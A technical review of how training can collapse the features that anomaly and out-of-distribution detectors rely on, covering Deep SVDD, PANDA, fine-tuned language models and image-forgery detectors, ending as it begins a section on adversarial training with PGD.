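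A detector can also benefit from features that generalise poorly. *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) examined a method that trains a network to recognise how far an image of a normal object has been rotated, then flags images on which the network does badly. Starting from features pretrained on ImageNet raised the network's accuracy at this task on anomalous images from 51.6% to 61.3%, while its accuracy on normal images slipped from 94.0% to 92.3%. The detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.901 to 0.866 because the method relies on the network failing outside the normal class, and the pretrained features generalised too well for that.

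### Deep SVDD and the constant function

One-class anomaly detection trains on normal examples only. Deep SVDD, introduced by Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, pulls the features of these examples towards a fixed centre c by minimising

(1/n) Σ_i ‖h(x_i) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖²

where W_l contains the weights of layer l and the second term is weight decay. The anomaly score of a new input is ‖h(x) − c‖². Ruff and colleagues hope that the network will learn what the normal examples have in common, leaving anomalies further from the centre.

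But a network that outputs c for every input reduces the first term to zero, and then no input is further from the centre than any other. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that a network can reach it in three ways:

- With all weights at zero, a network gives every input the same output c₀. If training can move the centre, or if c happens to equal c₀, this solution minimises the whole objective.
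- A layer with a bias, an added constant, can ignore its input and output only that constant. If the final layer has a bias, the network can set all its weights to zero and the bias to c. The weight decay above does not cover biases, so the total loss is zero.
- A bounded activation function can imitate a bias. If some feature lies between 0.5 and 2 for every input, a weight of 20 followed by a sigmoid gives an output between 0.99995 and 1.

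They therefore fix c at the average of the network's initial features, remove all biases and use unbounded activations such as ReLU.

These proofs show what permits collapse, but removing the biases doesn't necessarily prevent it. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so it can't give every possible input the same non-zero features. It can still give nearly the same features to inputs of similar length, which may be all a dataset contains. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) reports that Deep SVDD without biases collapsed to a single point at high learning rates.

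A network with biases does not always collapse, because a useless optimum does harm only if training gets close to it. At a low learning rate, Chong and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.679 on CIFAR-10 without biases and 0.677 with them. Reiss and colleagues put the biases back into the original network and saw no loss of detection performance.

A small loss is not evidence of collapse either. As with neural collapse, detection suffers only if the features of anomalies contract faster than those of normal inputs, or if the differences between them become too small for the computer to represent.

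Hypersphere collapse isn't overfitting, because the constant function achieves the same perfect loss on new normal inputs as on the training examples. Even unlimited training data would not remove this optimum. The collapsed layer no longer carries information about the input.

### Penalties against collapse

Chong and colleagues wanted to keep biases and tried two penalties. The first discourages low variance:

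max(0, d − v)

where v is the variance of the features in a batch, averaged over dimensions, and d is a threshold. They start d at 0.1 and divide it by ten every three epochs, so after 12 epochs it is only 0.00001 and barely restrains the network. A sufficiently small fixed threshold did prevent collapse at high learning rates, but it could severely hinder learning.

The second penalty adds a layer trained to predict random binary labels from the features, with new labels drawn at every step. Chong and colleagues reason that learning to separate inputs in random ways should keep the features apart. But no network can predict fresh random labels, so the lowest expected loss is log 2 per label, which the network reaches by giving both labels probability one half for every input. It can do this even when the features are the same for every input, so any benefit must come from the noise that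 the labels add to training.

The random labels appeared to help. On CIFAR-10 images with coloured strokes drawn over them as anomalies, AUROC rose from 0.857 ± 0.071 to 0.913 ± 0.036 over five runs. Both penalised versions still collapsed at high learning rates. Chong and colleagues also chose the best epoch using validation data that contained anomalies, which a one-class detector would not normally have.

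Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, change the network so that collapse becomes infinitely costly. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns the data distribution into a simple one, usually a Gaussian. In a uniformly scaling flow, the determinant of the Jacobian, which measures how much the network expands or shrinks volumes, is the same everywhere. If the target Gaussian has centre c and variance ½ in each direction, maximising the likelihood of the training data is the same as minimising

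average of ‖h(x) − c‖² − log|det J|

Suppose one-dimensional data have variance 1 and the network multiplies them by s. The objective is then s² − log s, where the first term is the Deep SVDD loss. The objective is lowest at s ≈ 0.71, where it equals about 0.85. At s = 0.01 it is 4.6, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero.

If the flow is a linear map, the best solution can be calculated exactly, and its score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean. This map gives every direction the same variance, which is called whitening. Reiss and colleagues found that whitening the initial features of Deep SVDD gave an average AUROC of 0.646 on CIFAR-10, against 0.648 after full training. In that setting, Deep SVDD's training evidently added almost nothing beyond what a closed-form calculation could provide.

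Abu Zaid and colleagues report consistent improvements from replacing ordinary flows with uniformly scaling ones in industrial anomaly detectors. Uniform scaling is guaranteed to prevent only the loss of volume, so some anomalies may still land near the centre.

### Stopping before the features deteriorate

PANDA, a method by Reiss and colleagues, fine-tunes an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet with the first term of the Deep SVDD loss. The pretrained features already separate many kinds of object, and fine-tuning can destroy that separation. Reiss and colleagues call it "catastrophic collapse" when all inputs, including anomalies, receive the same features, and they warn that features can lose useful distinctions well before then.

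In one of their runs, all test images moved towards the centre throughout training. Relative to the average distance of the training images, normal test images stayed about as far from the centre, while anomalies first moved away and then came back. AUROC rose and fell with the anomalies' relative distance. That the normal test images kept about the same relative distance also counts against overfitting as the explanation, since overfitting would have moved them away from the centre relative to the training images.

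Reiss and colleagues propose three ways to keep the early gain. The simplest stops after a fixed number of training steps, about 2,300 batches. The second saves a copy of the network every five epochs and gives each test input the score

max over t of ‖h_t(x) − c‖² / s_t

where h_t is the saved network at time t and s_t is its average squared distance on the training set. If s_t is 4, 1 and 0.01 at three checkpoints and an anomaly's squared distances are 12, 5 and 0.011, the ratios are 3, 5 and 1.1, and the score is 5. The collapsed final network does no harm because the maximum ignores it.

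The third method, elastic weight consolidation, adds the penalty

(λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

to the loss. Here θ_i⁰ is the pretrained value of weight i, and F_i is the average squared gradient of the pretraining loss with respect to it. Weights that mattered most for the original task therefore change least. The table gives average AUROCs, with nearest-neighbour distances as the score except in the per-input method.

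| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Fixed stop | Per-input stop | Elastic penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Fashion products | 0.945 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| Aerial images | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.943 |

A fixed stop matched or beat the elastic penalty on three of the five datasets, but on cats and dogs it made the detector worse than no fine-tuning. The best stopping time evidently varies, and finding it directly would require examples of anomalies. Averaged over the datasets, the per-input stop and the elastic penalty scored almost the same, at about 0.955.

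*Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (Gui, Wu and Fan, 2021) freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear map on its features. The map is trained to make each normal image similar, by cosine, to a combination of its nearest normal neighbours. With this objective alone, all anomaly scores fell to nearly zero, and AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.951, below the 0.966 obtained without any training. Adding a penalty for moving features away from their pretrained values raised AUROC to 0.970.

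Gui and colleagues attribute the failure to weights shrinking towards zero. But cosine similarity ignores length, so smaller features alone would not improve the loss. Mapping all features onto a single direction would make every cosine equal to 1, which is an extreme case of rank collapse. The AUROC of 0.951 also shows that scores can look identical on a chart and still rank examples largely correctly.

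### Detectors that succeed at the wrong task

De Melo Costa and colleagues describe a broader class, fixed-target detectors, whose training objective can destroy their signal. Such a detector trains a network m to reproduce a predetermined function of the input, T(x). Training minimises the average of ‖m(x) − T(x)‖² over the training inputs, and the residual ‖m(x) − T(x)‖ is the anomaly score. The target is T(x) = x for an autoencoder, T(x) = −x for contraction matching (a method for tabular data), and T(x) = c for Deep SVDD. These detectors work only while the network reproduces the target worse for anomalies than for normal inputs.

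Their proposition assumes that T is continuous and that a continuous network reaches zero loss. The network then agrees with T almost everywhere on the support of the training inputs, the region where such inputs can occur. Because both functions are continuous, they must agree throughout that region, so the residual is zero there. Every input in the region gets a score of 0, including any anomalies, so AUROC is 0.5.

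Whether this result covers the anomalies depends on how the detector is trained. Contraction matching and rectified flow, a related method, add noise to their training inputs, which spreads those inputs over the region where anomalies lie. An autoencoder or Deep SVDD trained on clean data has to match the target only on normal inputs. De Melo Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the claim about anomalies rests on experiments for these detectors.

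Even for noisy training, the proposition covers only the endpoint. It doesn't show that residuals shrink faster for anomalies than for normal inputs during training, or that the order of the residuals becomes noisy, so it doesn't predict a gradual decline in AUROC.

The experiments show a decline, which De Melo Costa and colleagues call convergence collapse. They trained three detectors for 3,000 epochs on a cardiotocography dataset, with three seeds each. Between its peak and the end of training, AUROC fell by 0.128 for the autoencoder, 0.051 for contraction matching and 0.017 for rectified flow, while the training loss kept falling. The proof doesn't cover the autoencoder, which had the largest drop, and the other two detectors ended far from chance.

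Measuring the drop from peak to final value also exaggerates small declines. The peak is the best value over many epochs, so the drop can't be negative, and random fluctuation alone can make it positive. A drop of 0.017 is weak evidence of a real decline, but a drop of 0.128 is hard to explain by fluctuation alone. In a second test, with six detectors trained for 100 epochs on six datasets, the drops ranged from 0.000 to 0.218.

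De Melo Costa and colleagues argue that this is not ordinary overfitting, because the best possible solution has no signal even with unlimited data. For contraction matching, they found that residuals on held-out normal inputs were close to those on training inputs, with a median difference of 0.01. This supports their argument well for that detector. They report no such comparison for the autoencoder, so its larger drop might be partly due to overfitting.

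Convergence collapse can also happen without feature collapse. A network that reproduces x or −x perfectly has kept all the information in its input. The residual no longer separates anomalies, but a nearest-neighbour detector could work as well on the network's output as on the original data. Deep SVDD is the exception because its target is constant, so a network that fits it perfectly gives every input the same output.

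Early stopping helps because it ends training before the network has learned the target everywhere. In an infinitely wide network, training for time τ at learning rate η fits a fraction 1 − exp(−ητσ) of each component of the target, where σ measures how easily the network learns that component. When ητσ = 3 for one component, the network has fitted 95% of it, but only 3% of a component whose σ is a hundred times smaller. In the cardiotocography experiment, the best epoch varied by more than a factor of 100 and depended on the seed, so a good stopping time from one run is a poor guide to another.

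The alternative they propose removes the network. For a new input q, it averages the training examples x_n with weights that fall with distance:

x̂(q) = Σ_n w_n x_n, with w_n proportional to exp(−‖q − x_n‖²/(2b²))

The score is ‖q − x̂(q)‖, where x̂(q) is the weighted average and b sets how quickly the weights fall. The average always lies within the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them, so the score is at least the distance from q to that region. With training examples at 0 and 10 on a line and b = 1, an input at 15 scores about 5, but an input at 5 scores 0 because the two examples average to 5. This lower bound only helps detect anomalies outside the convex hull, and De Melo Costa and colleagues did not separately test anomalies inside it.

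This detector averaged an AUROC of 0.871 over 47 tabular datasets, about level with the best trained detectors. For uses that need a trainable network, De Melo Costa and colleagues let the network adjust the weighted average by at most a fixed distance ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the decline from the peak stayed below 0.02 on 42 datasets, compared with 33 when the limit was too loose to have an effect. Average accuracy was no better than with the weighted average alone, so the network contributed little on most of these datasets.

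### Detectors of AI-generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images provide the best evidence that overfitting can compress features. These classifiers are trained on labelled real and fake images, and they often miss fakes from generators not in the training set. In *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a standard image network on a dataset with four kinds of face forgery. Early in training, the loss on real images was about a hundred times the loss on fakes. The researchers infer that the network quickly learned the few patterns shared by the fakes and treated everything else as real.

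A two-dimensional plot of the features fits this account: familiar fakes form one cluster, while unfamiliar fakes and real images share another. Such plots can distort distances, but if the full feature space has the same arrangement, this is feature collapse in the strict sense. Two principal components held nearly all the variance, but that alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because full neural collapse with two classes leaves variance in only one direction.

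Yan and colleagues also plot the network's two outputs against each other and take the straight line as proof that the network relies only on forgery patterns. But cross-entropy training changes the two outputs' weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts, so it tends to produce such a line whatever the features look like.

Whether this is strictly overfitting depends on what counts as new data. CNN-Spot, an earlier detector trained on fakes from the generator ProGAN, classified 99.99% of ProGAN test images correctly but averaged only 69.58% over 19 test sets, most of them from other generators. By the strict definition it did not overfit, because it was accurate on new images from the same source. But if each generator counts as one training example, the detector learned from a single example and failed to generalise to others. Of the three main cases, this is the only one that more varied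 training data could be expected to fix.

The method proposed by Yan and colleagues, Effort, starts from CLIP and limits what fine-tuning can change. Singular value decomposition writes each weight matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V have perpendicular columns and Σ is diagonal here, with entries that give the strength of each component. Effort freezes the strongest components and trains only the rest. In a matrix with strengths 5, 3 and 0.1, it might freeze the first two and train the third. One penalty keeps the trained directions perpendicular to the frozen ones, and another keeps the overall size of the matrix constant. The best version for generated images trained a single component per matrix, which for CLIP amounts to 0.19 million parameters out of 307 million.

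The next table compares ways of adapting CLIP. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. "Components" is the number of principal components needed to account for 90% of the variance. Yan and colleagues call this effective rank, but it differs from the entropy-based measure of that name.

| Adaptation | Components, faces | Score, faces | Components, general images | Accuracy, general images |
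|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frozen CLIP | 160 | – | 479 | 81.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 57 | 85.7 | 238 | 86.2% |
| LoRA | 137 | 89.4 | 304 | 93.0% |
| Effort | 159 | 95.6 | 316 | 95.2% |

The accuracy for frozen CLIP comes from training only a linear classifier on its features. The paper labels the face scores as accuracy, but they match its AUROCs on a dataset of celebrity deepfakes. It also calls the fall from 160 to 57 components a 64.4% loss of variance, but 64.4% is the share of components lost.

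Among the three fine-tuned versions, those with more components detected forgeries more accurately. Frozen CLIP had the most components but the lowest accuracy, so a detector evidently needs features that respond to forgeries as well as a varied feature space. On general images, Effort kept only 12 more components than LoRA, so rank is unlikely to explain the whole difference in accuracy. Limiting the number of trainable directions may itself improve accuracy, which fell from 95.2% to 92.1% when Effort trained 256 components per matrix instead of one.

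Most of the gain came from the split. On two deepfake test sets, average AUROC rose from 0.859 with full fine-tuning to 0.925 with the split, and to 0.941 when both penalties were added. Across the 19 test sets of general images, Effort beat the published results for a linear classifier on frozen CLIP by 13.81 points in accuracy and 9.27 points in average precision (how well a detector ranks fakes above real images). The paper's text swaps these two figures.

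Effort's weakest result was on images from a guided diffusion model, where its accuracy was 69.15% but its average precision was 95.39%. The detector scored most of these fakes higher than the real images, but its standard threshold of 0.5 separated the two poorly.

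## Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Pretraining gives a network features that training on a single downstream task would not. RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, learned by filling in hidden words in a large, varied body of text. Features that reflect grammar, topic and style help with this task, and they also carry traces of simple properties such as text length. Classifying newsgroup posts by topic requires only the topic information, so fine-tuning on topic labels does little to preserve the rest.

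Uppaal and colleagues measured how fine-tuning rearranges these features. In the original RoBERTa, the means of the newsgroup classes were 1.5° apart on average, measured from the origin, and each post was about 4.3° from its class mean. All the posts formed one narrow cluster, and texts from other sources formed separate clusters. After ten epochs of cross-entropy training, the class means were 92° apart and each post was about 14° from its class mean. The single newsgroup cluster had split into one cluster per topic.

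The classes became compact relative to the distances between them, but the familiar texts together covered far more of the space. An unfamiliar text 10° from the nearest class mean would have stood out before fine-tuning, but afterwards it is closer to that mean than a typical post is. According to Uppaal and colleagues, the fine-tuned network only partly maps such a text onto an existing class, leaving it in the gap between the most similar clusters. This is milder than strict feature collapse, because the text's features don't have to match those of any familiar text.

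### Representational collapse

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) defines representational collapse as "the degradation of generalizable representations of pre-trained models during the fine-tuning stage". The definition concerns how useful the features remain for other tasks, so it involves no OOD inputs. The paper also points out that distance from the original features is a poor measure of this damage, because adding a constant to every feature vector moves them all without losing any information.

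They measured it by probing, using tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding. In one experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise sentiment in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They then froze the network and trained a linear layer on its features for each of six other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst results of the methods they compared. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned on SST-2 and then on three more tasks in turn, testing after each step how well a new linear layer could recover sentiment. Its performance fell under ordinary fine-tuning and varied much less with their own method. A longer experiment cycled through four tasks three times, and their method again preserved the features better. A linear layer can fail even when the information is still present in a form it can't use, so these experiments measure the usefulness of the features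 more directly than the loss of information.

Their remedy, R3F, adds random noise z to the word embeddings x and penalises any change in the prediction:

task loss + λ KL_S(g(f(x)) ‖ g(f(x + z)))

Here f is the network up to its final features, g is the classifier, and KL_S measures how much two probability distributions differ. A variant, R4F, also limits how much g can amplify differences between features. R3F uses less compute than earlier methods that search for the most damaging noise. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, an ordinary training step is equivalent to three forward passes, an R3F step to four, and a step of those earlier methods to at least six.

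But the penalty compares the fine-tuned network with itself, not with the original features, so a network that gave every text the same features would incur no penalty. Aghajanyan and colleagues argue that limiting changes in the output also limits changes in the features, but they assume in their derivation that the classifier is invertible. A classifier that maps a thousand features to two outputs is not invertible, so the features can change in any direction that doesn't affect the outputs.

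A later replication supports this. In *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the older language model BERT-large on one of eight tasks, then trained linear layers for 12 other tasks. The average score on those 12 was 39.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 38.5 after R3F.

Their own method, REPINA, compares the new features f_fin with the original ones f_pre:

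task loss + λ min_φ Σ_x ‖f_pre(x) − φ(f_fin(x))‖²

The function φ is meant to reconstruct the original features from the new ones. In the strict version, φ leaves its input unchanged, so any change to the features incurs a penalty. In the looser version, φ is a small neural network, which can undo a shift or a rotation without penalty but can't restore information the new features have lost. The strict version scored 48.1 in the probing test and the loose one 47.1. Their average gains over ordinary fine-tuning on seven GLUE tasks were 1.7 and 2.0 points.

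Razdaibiedina and colleagues also propose measuring collapse by the geometric mean of the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between features. For the top 20 eigenvalues, the mean was 14 after ordinary fine-tuning, 22 with strict REPINA and 13 with the loose version. The loose version kept much more usable information than ordinary fine-tuning without spreading the features more widely. The measure depends on scale (doubling every feature vector quadruples it), so effective rank is a safer guide to how many directions are in use.

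Training with REPINA requires the pretrained model's features for every training text, but the finished model takes no more compute to run. The out-of-distribution experiments measured accuracy on shifted data, and better accuracy there does not guarantee better detection.

### When the domain changes

Two studies from 2023 tested detection directly. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten epochs and evaluated detectors on its penultimate layer after each epoch. The table shows results for the Mahalanobis detector with two training losses, cross-entropy and a supervised contrastive loss. RTE contains sentences from news and Wikipedia, and IMDB contains long film reviews. The two sets in the last pair come from the same collection of news articles but cover different topics.

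| Familiar and unfamiliar texts | Loss | Accuracy, epoch 1 | Accuracy, epoch 10 | FPR95, original | FPR95, epoch 1 | FPR95, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Newsgroups, RTE | Cross-entropy | 79.1% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| Newsgroups, RTE | Contrastive | 76.3% | 86.2% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 24.8% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | Cross-entropy | 93.8% | 93.9% | 0.4% | 25.4% | 61.8% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | Contrastive | 92.8% | 93.8% | 0.4% | 38.1% | 80.0% |
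| News topics, new topics | Cross-entropy | 74.5% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 47.9% |
| News topics, new topics | Contrastive | 66.7% | 88.4% | 93.9% | 65.6% | 46.5% |

With newsgroups as the familiar set, the detector rejected essentially every RTE text when it used the original features. After ten epochs of fine-tuning with the contrastive loss, the best of the three training methods tested on this pair, it accepted 24.8% of them. Detection got worse over the epochs, though not at every step, while accuracy rose. Most of these figures come from single runs, but repeating some experiments three times gave similar results, and the gap between the original and fine-tuned features is far too large to be noise.

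Uppaal and colleagues measured how much further, on average, RTE texts lay from their nearest class mean than newsgroup posts did. Under cross-entropy, this gap widened from 26.6° to 29.7° between the first and tenth epochs, while AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.945. The detector ranked more individual texts wrongly even though the two groups had moved apart on average, so the average distances alone would have hidden the decline.

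In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined what information a model loses during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and measured the detector's AUROC at each saved checkpoint, with IMDB as the OOD set. They also trained two probes on each checkpoint's features, one to estimate sentence length and the other to judge whether two neighbouring words were swapped. As fine-tuning went on, AUROC and the accuracy of both probes declined, while sentiment accuracy tended to rise.

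Length is an obvious cue for telling IMDB reviews from SST-2 sentences, because the reviews average 230 tokens and the sentences average 19. FPR95 on this pair was 0.01% with the original features and 91.3% with the fine-tuned ones. Counting words would also separate the two sets very well, so the 0.01% is little evidence of how the original features handle harder changes of domain. When Chen and colleagues used Twitter posts as the familiar set and Wikipedia comments as the unfamiliar one, FPR95 rose from 44.4% with the original features to 88.5% with the fine-tuned ones.

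The parallel decline in AUROC and probe accuracy suggests that one may have caused the other but doesn't establish it, since many quantities drift in one direction during training. Interventions give better evidence. If fine-tuning harms detection by damaging the pretrained features, protecting those features should improve detection. In Chen and colleagues' experiments it helped, but only partly.

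### When the topic is new

Fine-tuning instead improves detection when unfamiliar texts belong to new classes from the same domain. On the news topics, fine-tuning with the contrastive loss raised the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC from 0.816 to 0.925 and the Mahalanobis detector's from 0.550 to 0.877. Uppaal and colleagues list the same figures for cross-entropy in their main table, apparently by mistake, since their results for each epoch give 0.924 and 0.887. After fine-tuning, both detectors still accepted nearly half of the articles on new topics at the usual threshold.

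Chen and colleagues found the same split across eight pairs of datasets, with five random seeds each. In the four pairs where the domain changed, fine-tuning raised the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 from 29.9% to 81.0%. In the other four, which involved new news topics or new kinds of chatbot request, it lowered FPR95 from 70.7% to 33.9%. The DINOv2 run on single-domain images showed the same pattern.

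The two results are compatible because fine-tuning strengthens the information that helps predict the labels. As with the tissue slides, what all the familiar texts share, such as their source and broad style, does not help separate the classes, so fine-tuning weakens information about it. Topics do differ between the classes, so fine-tuning strengthens the features that separate them, and a new topic often differs from the old ones along some of the same directions. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a paradox in which the fine-tuning needed for a task degrades the geometry needed for detection, but this holds only for information about what the familiar texts share.

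The amount of weakened information that is lost varies between dataset pairs. With newsgroups and RTE, a detector refitted to the fine-tuned features still had an AUROC of 0.952, so those features kept much of the signal. With SST-2 and IMDB, the FPR95 of 91.3% is close to what would be expected from strict feature collapse, although a classifier trained to separate the two datasets might still find differences that the Mahalanobis distance misses.

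Some of the improvement on new classes was possible without fine-tuning. RoBERTa usually summarizes a text with the vector at a special first token. When Chen and colleagues instead averaged all the tokens' vectors from the first and last layers of the original network, FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% for new classes but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% for changes of domain. The original network already represented many of the relevant distinctions, but they were harder to detect from the first token's vector.

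### Stopping early or holding the features in place

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, but how much it helps depends heavily on the task. On newsgroups, about three-quarters of the rise in FPR95 had already happened by the end of the first epoch. Stopping there instead of after ten epochs would lower FPR95 by 6 to 7 points, but it would also lower accuracy by 7 to 10. On IMDB, accuracy was almost at its peak after one epoch, so stopping there would lower FPR95 by 36 to 42 points and accuracy by at most one. For new topics, however, stopping after one epoch would make the Mahalanobis detector worse, so no single epoch is best for a developer who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar text to expect.

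Training only a new linear classifier on frozen features would avoid the damage, but in Uppaal and colleagues' test on newsgroups, it reached only about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 86% after ten.

Chen and colleagues tried several compromises between these extremes. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95, averaged over the four pairs of each kind.

| Features | Change of domain | New classes |
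|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuned, weights pulled towards original values | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Fine-tuned, classifier learns ten times faster | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned, classifier trained first | 60.3% | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned, contrastive loss with a margin | 51.7% | 37.6% |
| Original and fine-tuned scores combined | 36.9% | 36.1% |

Training the classifier first helps because a randomly initialised classifier otherwise causes large, arbitrary changes to the pretrained layers. The margin loss pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart only until they are a set distance from each other. Both methods make detection of new classes somewhat worse, and neither performs nearly as well as the original features when the domain changes. Pulling the weights towards their original values barely helps, perhaps because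 small changes to many weights can still add up to a large change in the features.

### Keeping an untouched copy

The last row of the table comes from GNOME, Chen and colleagues' own method, which runs the original network alongside the fine-tuned one. It computes a text's Mahalanobis distance in each network, subtracts the mean distance for familiar validation texts, divides by the standard deviation of those distances, and averages the two results.

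Suppose familiar texts have an average distance of 10 in both networks, with a standard deviation of 5 in the original and 4 in the fine-tuned one. A text with distances of 40 and 12 then gets scores of 6 and 0.5, which average to 3.25. The text still stands out, even though its distance in the fine-tuned network is close to average. Averaging weakens the stronger signal, which explains why GNOME does slightly worse than the better network on each kind of shift. But GNOME can be used without knowing which kind will occur, and its overall FPR95 of 36.5% was well below the 44.6% of the best single detector.

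Using both the original and the fine-tuned network requires a second pass for every input and memory for a second set of weights. An ensemble of five fine-tuned networks still had an average FPR95 of 55.4%, so the improvement comes from the difference between the two networks and not from the extra computation. If developers fine-tune with LoRA, they can recover the original network by switching off the small set of added weights. Keeping both networks then takes almost no extra memory, but each input still needs two passes.

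A generative language model allows another comparison between the two copies. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text by

S(x) = p_original(x)/p_fine-tuned(x)

where each p is the probability that a model assigns to the whole text. Fine-tuning makes familiar texts more probable, so a high ratio suggests an unfamiliar one.

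Either model's probability alone can be badly misleading, because every additional word lowers it. Suppose a long newsgroup post has a log probability of −900 under the original model and −850 under the fine-tuned one, while a short unfamiliar sentence has −60 and −65. Both models assign the sentence a far higher probability than the post. The log ratio of the original model's probability to the fine-tuned model's is −50 for the post and 5 for the sentence, and the higher value correctly marks the sentence as unfamiliar. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and RTE as the OOD set for newsgroups, AUROC was 0.063 for the original model's probability and 1.000 for the ratio.

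This detector reads the models' outputs, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the feature space, but it needs two full passes through a large model. *Trust The Typical* criticises such ratios for the computation they require and for relying on the assumption that the original model covers every kind of anomaly. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses the ratio as its main baseline and reports that new classes within a domain remain much harder to detect than changes of domain.

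### Larger models

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the tests on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, distance detectors reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size when the domain changed. New classes were harder to detect, but larger models did better. On banking requests, where half of the request types were unfamiliar, the AUROC of a cosine-distance detector rose from 0.891 with the smallest model to 0.956 with the largest. Fine-tuning further improved detection of new classes.

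They also found that detection declined less when they trained the model to write out the name of the class than when they trained a separate classifier. Writing a name uses the same kind of prediction as pretraining, so it may require less change to the features. They used LoRA for this training, which limits how much the model changes, so full fine-tuning may reduce detection more.

More recently, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether large models still need fine-tuning to detect new classes. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, they fitted one mean and one covariance matrix to frozen features, without class labels. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a chatbot, AUROC rose from 0.856 with a Qwen3 language model of 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 with one of 4 billion. The best BERT model adapted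 to the familiar texts reached 0.821. In a hard image test, with 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar set, average AUROC rose from 0.707 with the smallest of three DINOv3 vision models to 0.887 with the largest.

These gains show that frozen features have become much better at separating new classes, but the comparison with BERT changes both the model and the training. Barkley and colleagues kept Qwen3 and DINOv3 frozen, so their results don't rule out that fine-tuning would improve those models too. Larger models also don't always have better features. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the large version of the original RoBERTa had an FPR95 of 58.7% when the domain changed, nearly twice that of the smaller version.

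Detection with a frozen model adds the least computation when the model already does the main task, because the Mahalanobis detector reuses features that the model computes for that task. Barkley and colleagues tested a more elaborate detector, which added only 5.4 milliseconds per input to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. *ReMaD* (2026) extends this idea by using statistics of frozen features for both classification and OOD detection, including in domains that are new to the model. Where that is accurate enough, developers can avoid fine-tuning and its trade-off.

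The evidence suggests that fine-tuning harms detection differently in models that combine images and text. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examines CLIP after prompt tuning, which trains the input vectors of a text prompt. Tuning improved detection on the classes used for training, but detection dropped significantly when the familiar images came from other classes or styles. The paper attributes this drop to forgotten pretrained knowledge, as does *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). But tuning only the text prompt leaves the image network unchanged, so the image features can't have collapsed. It changes the text vectors that the detector compares with those features, and restoring the original prompts would undo the damage.

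## Adversarial training and the detection of attacked inputs

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Developers can train the classifier to resist such attacks or add a detector that flags attacked inputs. The two defences may conflict, because this training encourages the network to treat an attacked image like the original, while a detector that reads the network's features works only if the two images produce different features.

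### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the network weights that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

where L is the cross-entropy loss, δ is a perturbation and ε limits its size. Under the most common limit, the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, which is usually 8/255 for small photographs.

A worst-case perturbation changes a linear classifier's score far more than random noise does. Suppose the classifier computes w · x for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the more damaging direction changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically changes it by only about 0.017, because most of the changes cancel.

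In a deep network, no simple formula gives the worst perturbation, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + α sign(∇L(f(x_k), y)))

Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π brings the image back within the limit. The network then trains on the final perturbed image.

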